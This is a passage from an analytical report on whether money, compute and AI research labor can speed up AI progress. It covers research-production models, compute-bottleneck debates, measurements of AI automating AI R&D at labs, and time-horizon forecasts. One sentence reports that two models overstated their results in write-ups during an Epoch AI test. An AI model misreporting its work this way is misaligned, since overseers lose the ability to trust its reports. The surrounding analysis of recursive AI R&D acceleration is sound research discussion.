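Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, the same measure of prediction error that OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than the others and scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, so the improvement had not stopped by late 2026.

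Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if the compute is used mainly to find better methods.

### Why steady progress takes more and more research

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of how research produces ideas in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **A** is algorithmic efficiency, and **dA/dt** is the speed at which it improves.
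- **E** is research effort. Whitfill and colleagues count only experimental compute, on the assumption that chips limit research more than people do. They also sketch a version that includes researchers.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort adds, and was about 0.6 in the earlier example of duplicated research.
- **β** (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At zero, constant effort would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. Above zero, each gain makes the next percentage gain harder.

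Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which requires

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

with both growth rates in logarithms. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.6 and that efficiency is currently improving at a threefold yearly rate. The table shows algorithmic efficiency under three research budgets, starting from 1:

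| After | Effort triples every year | Effort doubles every year | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 years | 27 | 14 | 6.2 |

A company with a constant budget still makes progress, but less each year. In the third year, efficiency improves only about 1.5-fold. To keep tripling efficiency every year, the company must use 27 times as much research effort after three years. If β were twice as large as λ, effort would have to grow ninefold every year.

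The ratio is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, because efficiency, research staff and computing capacity all roughly tripled each year. They also cite studies of other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress took more and more research. With a ratio of 1, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to the growth rate of research compute. Research compute cannot grow faster than chip supply for long, and chip supply grows 1.9- to 2.5-fold a year.

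### Can experimental compute buy ideas?

AI companies spend as though it can. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Two Chinese developers disclosed comparable figures when they sold shares to the public:

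| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The other 90% of OpenAI's budget covered the search for new ideas, but also machine-written training data, trial versions of planned models and models that OpenAI never released. These shares are estimates with wide margins of error, because developers seldom disclose exactly how much compute a model took.

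OpenAI showed the same priority with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

Companies' spending reflects how useful they believe experiments are, but it doesn't measure how much progress the experiments produce. Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown steadily for years, so either could appear to cause the other. A company could measure the effect of compute by giving randomly chosen teams more chips and comparing their results with those of other teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both.

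Gundlach and colleagues offer one reason to think compute matters for discovery. If a method's advantage appears only in large models, a company that can afford only small tests may discard it. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and nobody knows how many they would find.

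Even if experiments do produce ideas, a larger budget raises the chance of an advance but can't guarantee when it will come. Suppose each exploratory project has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a major advance. A company that runs 200 such projects has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Doubling the budget to run 400 projects raises that to 87%, which leaves a 13% chance of no major advance.

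### Cheap ideas that mattered

The transformer is the strongest evidence that algorithmic ideas can be discovered without a large cluster. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 Google paper that introduced it, reports training its best model in three and a half days on eight chips. Almost any university laboratory could have paid for that run, although large companies later collected most of the benefit.

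The Chinchilla rule, which Gundlach and colleagues rank second to the transformer, was also free to apply. Finding it cost more, because DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes.

People remember these successes more easily than the thousands of cheap ideas that failed, so they are little evidence of how likely the next cheap idea is to work. They do show that the money spent on a discovery is a poor guide to its value. The timing of discoveries is just as hard to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a forecast that extended the trend in ability up to September 2024. The forecast was too low, probably because OpenAI and others then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although it makes the models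 more expensive to run.

### How ideas spread

A company that is behind doesn't have to repeat the search. Denain and Wu list several ways it can learn from the leaders:

- It can read their papers and hear rumors about unpublished work.
- It can train on answers from a leading model, which researchers call distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability for 3% of its training compute.
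- It can study how a model behaves and work out how its developer built it.
- It can simply learn that something is possible, and concentrate its own research there.

By hiring a rival's staff, a lab can also learn the practical details that papers leave out. Every competitor can see from published loss curves how much improvement is available, though not how to achieve it.

Imitation can be aggressive. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train MiniMax's own models. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, because others had already done the exploring. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

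The compute that followers need can fall quickly. At MIRI's rate of 60-fold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take less than 2 × 10²⁴ a year later. At the sixfold rate, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵. This fall also makes laws that identify models by their training compute less reliable, as the section on governments discusses.

Leading companies try to slow the spread of their ideas. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

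Secrecy can widen the leaders' advantage for a while. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers will still reach any given level of ability eventually, as long as some progress reaches the whole field. But methods that are useful mainly at large scale help a small developer less, even when it knows exactly how they work, because it would still need the chips.

### Verdicts for ideas

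| Kind of idea | One firm | The industry |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that rivals already use | Buyable now, by hiring, reading and distillation | Nothing to buy, because the industry already has them |
| Many small improvements to known methods | Buyable now, for a firm with enough chips and researchers | Same as chips, and each gain costs more than the last |
| Efficiency gains from better data | Buyable now, in part | Buyable now where a computer can check the work |
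| A new kind of architecture or training method by a given date | Not for sale | Not for sale |

Money is therefore a good substitute for original ideas at a company a year behind the leader. The leader has no one to copy, but it can pay for more experiments. The Jones model implies that it must keep increasing that spending just to maintain its pace.

Money can make a major discovery more likely, but it cannot set the date. A company that funds a wide range of experiments every year may well make one, and the industry as a whole is more likely to, because many companies are searching at once. If a forecast depends on a new method by 2028, however, no budget can guarantee that the method will arrive in time.

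## Whether AI systems can replace scarce researchers

Few people can lead AI research, and higher pay mostly moves them between companies. If AI systems could do the same work, a developer could get more research labor by using more chips. This has already started. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

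Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a future in which AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs. One leading developer's chips could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. But these AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, so progress could speed up many times over or stall for lack of compute.

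### A formula for research effort

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. Applied to AI research, it reads:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- **Y** is the speed at which AI software improves.
- **K** is compute for experiments, and **L** is research labor from people and AI systems. Y, K and L all equal 1 today.
- **α** (alpha) is the weight on compute, here 0.5.
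- **ρ** (rho) sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means an elasticity below one.

Suppose ρ is −0.2, compute stays at 1 and labor grows tenfold. Then L^ρ is 0.63, the bracket comes to 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula gives 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress could therefore never run more than 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company added.

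The table shows the speed of progress for other values of ρ, with compute fixed:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

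With ten times the labor, most rows give similar answers, so a modest speed-up today says little about where the ceiling is.

The ceiling also depends on α, which is roughly compute's share of research spending if companies divide their budgets sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up a third of development costs. That would make α two-thirds and lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

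The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a company that had reached it could speed up only as fast as it got more compute.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' choices. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, research compute and chip rental prices.

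Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to swap. The elasticity, written σ (sigma), is the slope of this relationship:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

With research compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, well above one, so a shortage of compute would not cap progress.

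Because small tests may be a poor guide to much larger models, Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of a leading training run a company could afford. With this measure, σ was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too. The result reversed because leading training runs grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive even as compute got cheaper.

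They ask readers to treat both results with caution. The dataset covers only four companies, counts all staff as equally skilled researchers, and relies on estimates for many of the wages. The weakest number is research compute, which they assumed was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute that year, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio.

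The contrast held in most of their checks, but one check weakens the optimistic result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one.

The study therefore cannot settle whether compute will limit automated research. It finds that the answer depends on how well researchers can predict the behavior of large models from small experiments.

### The case for a compute limit

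Epoch AI has argued that AI progress driven by software alone would run into this limit. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and each new idea takes more experiments as the easy ideas run out. Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity in AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the figure for labor and capital is about 0.7. At that value, it expected the acceleration to end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

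Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson accepts this arithmetic but gives several reasons why the manufacturing figure may not apply:

- **Range.** Economists estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two. Automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula that far.
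- **Time.** Estimates over longer periods give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers might reorganize their work in days.
- **Quality.** The estimates describe what happens when a business adds workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- **Other routes.** Developers need only one way forward that uses little compute, such as better experiment design or better training data.

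If the formula fails over large ranges, it can't support Epoch AI's limit or Davidson's own preferred values of ρ, between −0.2 and 0. Davidson chose those values mainly because, after conversations with AI researchers, the ceilings implied by lower values seemed implausibly low, which is an informed judgment rather than a measurement.

A stronger reply is that when researchers halve the compute needed to train a model to a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. A skeptic would answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. But Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the world's compute for ten years, so the number of such experiments fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

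Most of the 2026 Claude models needed no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A company with a million H100-equivalents, running at a third of peak speed, could do that much computation in about three and a half days, and an experiment 1% of that size in less than an hour. If leading runs stay at this size, such a company would have enough compute for even large experiments.

But the past decade can't show what happens when compute stops growing, because it never did.

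Davidson concludes that a compute shortage probably would not block the early stages of an acceleration but could stop it later. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Under the CES formula, compute could matter earlier than this implies. With 1,000 times the labor, progress is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0.

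### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value of ρ. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no added people or chips, and find that the product of three quantities must exceed one:

return to research × gain in research effort from better models × gain in ability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. It was set at 1 because efficiency and effort had each roughly tripled every year.

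The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, measures the gain in ability. A one-unit rise in the natural log of efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5.

The gain in research effort is the unknown factor. For the product to exceed one, each point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

When the return is 1, a company has to double its research effort each time efficiency doubles to keep the same pace. If the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency make AI researchers useful enough to double research effort, progress sustains itself. If they more than double it, progress accelerates.

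Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Over roughly that period, the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude rose from about nothing to fourfold:

ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% for each point

That is below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain even lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did.

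The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold for each point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The table assumes that research effort still triples each year. The sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would lower the threshold to about the level that Cunningham and colleagues estimate AI has already reached. But research effort may also have grown faster, since companies now use far more AI agents, and that would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' answer of "not yet" is reasonable, though the data behind it are weak.

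An acceleration could also fade. Suppose training depends on two steps that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, total compute would only halve. In a METR test cited by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but after a few thousand dollars per run, further spending brought almost nothing. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

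### Two other calculations

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways AI systems can improve at research: they can learn to do a larger share of the tasks, or do the same tasks with less compute. Without efficiency gains, taking on more tasks spreads the same chips over more work, while efficiency gains alone leave people as the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of improvement to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

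In Tadepalli's baseline, each kind of improvement must score above 1. The share of tasks scores 3.45 and efficiency only 1.07, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli varied the inputs 200,000 times, both scores exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because it reflects the spread of published estimates and not what is happening inside companies now.

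The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the argument between Epoch AI and Davidson. But it does show that AI research could fail to accelerate itself even if compute didn't limit experiments.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. They calculate that, with these returns, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else became scarce. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They think AI has not reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

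### How much research AI did in 2026

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Five or six months earlier, it was about 1%. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its work into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude could do it. Claude models did the rating, and Anthropic has not published the task list or the individual scores.

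The 26% figure is the share of the work Claude leads, not a measure of how fast AI improves. If Claude did that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, all the work would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, from August to October, measured speed more directly. Its main result, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Claude's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

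Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an immediate compute limit. But the scores mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check the judgment because Anthropic removed material from the report.

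Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

It is also unclear how much extra labor would double the pace of progress. Anthropic said this would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough. The CES formula roughly reproduces both answers at ρ = −0.2. Doubling the pace takes about 4.5 times the labor if compute has a weight of 0.5, and about 38 times if the weight is 0.75. The two estimates could therefore differ mainly in how much they assume research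 depends on compute.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress as of October, though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed a recent above-trend model to more compute and organizational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the documentation for that model, Gemini 4 Argon, lists Google's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

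*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the October report may describe different things. The October report relied on an index of ability, which had risen steadily, while the interview was about the pace of releases, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on measurements.

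### Whether AI can find new ideas

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. The gains in 2026 are clearest in engineering. The evidence on research is less favorable, though it comes from small tests.

In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent one. The test measures whether AI can find a substantial new idea, but it covers only one idea,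 and the models might have done better with another.

In a similar test, AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected both results. As *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues, success on narrow tasks that a computer can check does not show that agents can do open-ended research.

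AI systems' research judgment is improving, though. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the question, so this is consistent with the failures in the longer tests.

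The experiments cost only thousands of dollars, yet the models fell well short of people. In these tests, a lack of ideas held the models back more than a lack of compute. Compute may become the main limit later, if the models produce more ideas worth testing.

### Verdicts for AI research labor

| Kind of work | One firm | The industry |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, running and monitoring experiments | Buyable now | Same as chips |
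| Improving methods where a computer can check the result | Buyable now, but with quickly shrinking gains | Same as chips, but with quickly shrinking gains |
| Choosing research questions and finding major new ideas | Buyable now from people, by outbidding rivals; not for sale from AI | Reallocated, not expanded, as long as only people can do it |
| Compute to test the ideas | Buyable now for most firms | Buyable after a wait |

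A company can now buy much of the engineering labor that AI research needs by paying for chips to run AI agents. Experiments need the same chips, so running more agents leaves less compute to test what they propose unless the company also gets more chips. Agents help most at a company with spare chips and good researchers who spend much of their time on engineering. A company that lacks people with good research judgment can run thousands of agents and still test the wrong ideas.

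## Putting the constraints into a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast turns verdicts about inputs into dates. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a path for each input, showing how much of it a leading developer and the whole industry could have in each coming year.
2. For each year, find the input that allows the least growth.
3. Convert the resulting growth in compute and algorithms into a measure of ability.
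4. Change the assumptions one at a time and see how far the dates move.

The conversion into ability is the hardest step, because ability has no natural unit.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of human work, which agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to the project, so an employee who knows it would need less time.

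*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes. Growth has since sped up. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

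These figures are less precise than the early ones. METR warned in May that its older set of tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, because the best models could already do most of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November set includes much longer tasks.

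AI systems did worse on more open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon forecast therefore applies mostly to work that a computer can check.

### From compute growth to time horizons

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to this trend. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. With growth rates in logarithms, this gives

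growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ (gamma) is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. They then applied the Jones model described earlier, with experimental compute as the only input, so that in the long run A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, this gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

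As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. OpenAI's history fits this, because its research compute and its models' horizons grew at steady, nearly equal rates from 2018 to 2025. But the causal claim rests on the assumed formulas, since two steady trends cannot prove that one causes the other.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should grow about 3.4-fold a year and double in just under seven months, as it did until 2025.

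They also tested whether γ is constant, using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same training method but differ in compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for the largest Llama models having been trained on too little text for their size.

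The line still bent slightly at the top, which suggests that extra compute may bring smaller gains at large scale. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it included only two families.

### The forecast delays

They projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

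| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | About 2 years later than the trend |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | About 7 years later than the trend |

The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone because models reach the easy ones before compute growth slows. Models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the progress toward 80% falls in the slow period. If gains from compute shrink at large scale, the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two.

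The forecast depends on treating chips as the only input to research, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out progress driven by AI systems doing research alone. In an appendix, they add human staff to the formula, and halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume staff grows 1.6-fold a year. AI research labor can grow much faster than that, and if it made progress self-sustaining, horizons could keep rising quickly after compute growth slowed.

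The horizon has also grown faster than the seven-month baseline predicted. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026 and 40 hours in early 2028, but the reported figure is already about 40 hours. If the horizon slowed to doubling every seven months today, one-month tasks at 50% success would still arrive in early 2028. At the current pace, they would arrive in mid-2027. METR has changed its tasks since measuring GPT-5, so the comparison is rough, but 2033 now looks much too late.

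The milestone at 80% success may hold up better than the one at 50%. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons*, a post about horizons growing tenfold a year, noticed that the 50% and 80% figures had begun to diverge after years of moving together. Noise in the recent 50% figures could explain the divergence.

None of this shows that a compute slowdown would be harmless, because the slowdown hasn't happened yet. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If compute still grows fourfold a year, the multiplier is now about 1.7, nearly twice its old value. If γ hasn't changed, algorithms would have to be improving about 40-fold a year to explain that, far more than most estimates. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks may have raised γ, and AI systems may be speeding up research. These explanations lead to different forecasts. A company can keep using AI researchers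 after its chip supply stops growing quickly, but a higher γ means that each compute slowdown reduces horizon growth more.

### Does algorithmic progress slow down with compute?

Genewein and colleagues use a simpler method. They multiply annual gains from hardware (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithms (3-fold) to get about 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold.

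If investment stopped growing, compute growth would fall from 3.75-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold, and progress would run at about 62% of its former speed (ln 4.5 ÷ ln 11.25). In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, algorithms slow down together with compute, so progress would fall to about 31% of its former speed (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3.75). The loss of speed is nearly twice as large in the second case, so forecasters need to state which assumption they use.

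### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

Compute growth at the leading AI developers is a poor guide to growth across the industry, because the leaders can still increase their share of the total. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. Adding xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta probably brought the total to less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because only OpenAI has disclosed its total capacity.

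In Epoch AI's example, a 20% share that grows by a third each year reaches about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling their compute after that, the two companies would need the industry's capital spending to more than double every year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual output, so $8 trillion would be close to 8% of today's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

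OpenAI's plans already imply slightly slower growth in data center capacity. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Better chips would raise growth in computing power to perhaps 3.3-fold a year.

### A worked example

If compute grows fourfold a year and the task horizon doubles every four months, close to the current pace, the horizon would double six times in two years, a 64-fold gain. It would lengthen from one working week today to about 2,560 hours, or 1.3 years of one person's work.

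| Assumption | Doublings of the horizon per year | Time for a 64-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows fourfold a year | 3 | 2 years |
| Compute grows twofold, and the horizon slows in proportion | 1.5 | 4 years |
| Compute grows fourfold for one more year, then twofold | 3, then 1.5 | 3 years |
| Compute grows twofold, but 40% of current progress does not depend on it | 2.1 | About 2.8 years |

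The last row assumes that AI researchers produce the part of current progress that the old multiplier doesn't account for, and that this part continues when chips become scarcer. AI researchers also run on chips, so the true answer would probably be between 2.8 and 4 years.

A fuller forecast lets the growth rates change from year to year. Suppose the computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and 1.9-fold afterwards, roughly the rate that ASML's expansion would allow. The leaders begin with 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and quadruple their compute every year until they reach 80% of the total, where their share stops growing because other companies keep the rest. The horizon starts at one working week at the end of 2026.

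| Year | Growth of the world's compute | Growth of the leaders' compute | Leaders' share at year-end | Horizon at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 30% | 1 week |
| 2027 | 2.6-fold | 4-fold | 47% | 2 months |
| 2028 | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 74% | 1.3 years |
| 2029 | 2.1-fold | 2.3-fold | 80% | 4.5 years |
| 2030 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 80% | 13 years |

The leaders' own money and building speed determine the pace until 2028, and the industry's chip supply does from 2029. If the leaders could keep quadrupling, the horizon would reach ten years at the end of 2029, about nine months earlier than in the constrained path. Nobody can test an AI system on a task that takes a person ten years, so the later rows are extrapolations and only weak evidence of what such a system could do.

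Electricity could make the slowdown come sooner. SemiAnalysis's forecast for American data centers implies that yearly construction will grow about 1.4-fold a year until 2030. If each new gigawatt also delivers a third more computing power every year, new American compute grows about 1.9-fold a year. If that rate held for the whole world from 2027, the leaders would reach their maximum share of 80% in 2028, and the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about 6 years instead of 13. Lowering the leaders' maximum share to 50% has almost the same effect.

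### What published forecasts assume

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Individual forecasters are more specific, but four of them still differ widely.

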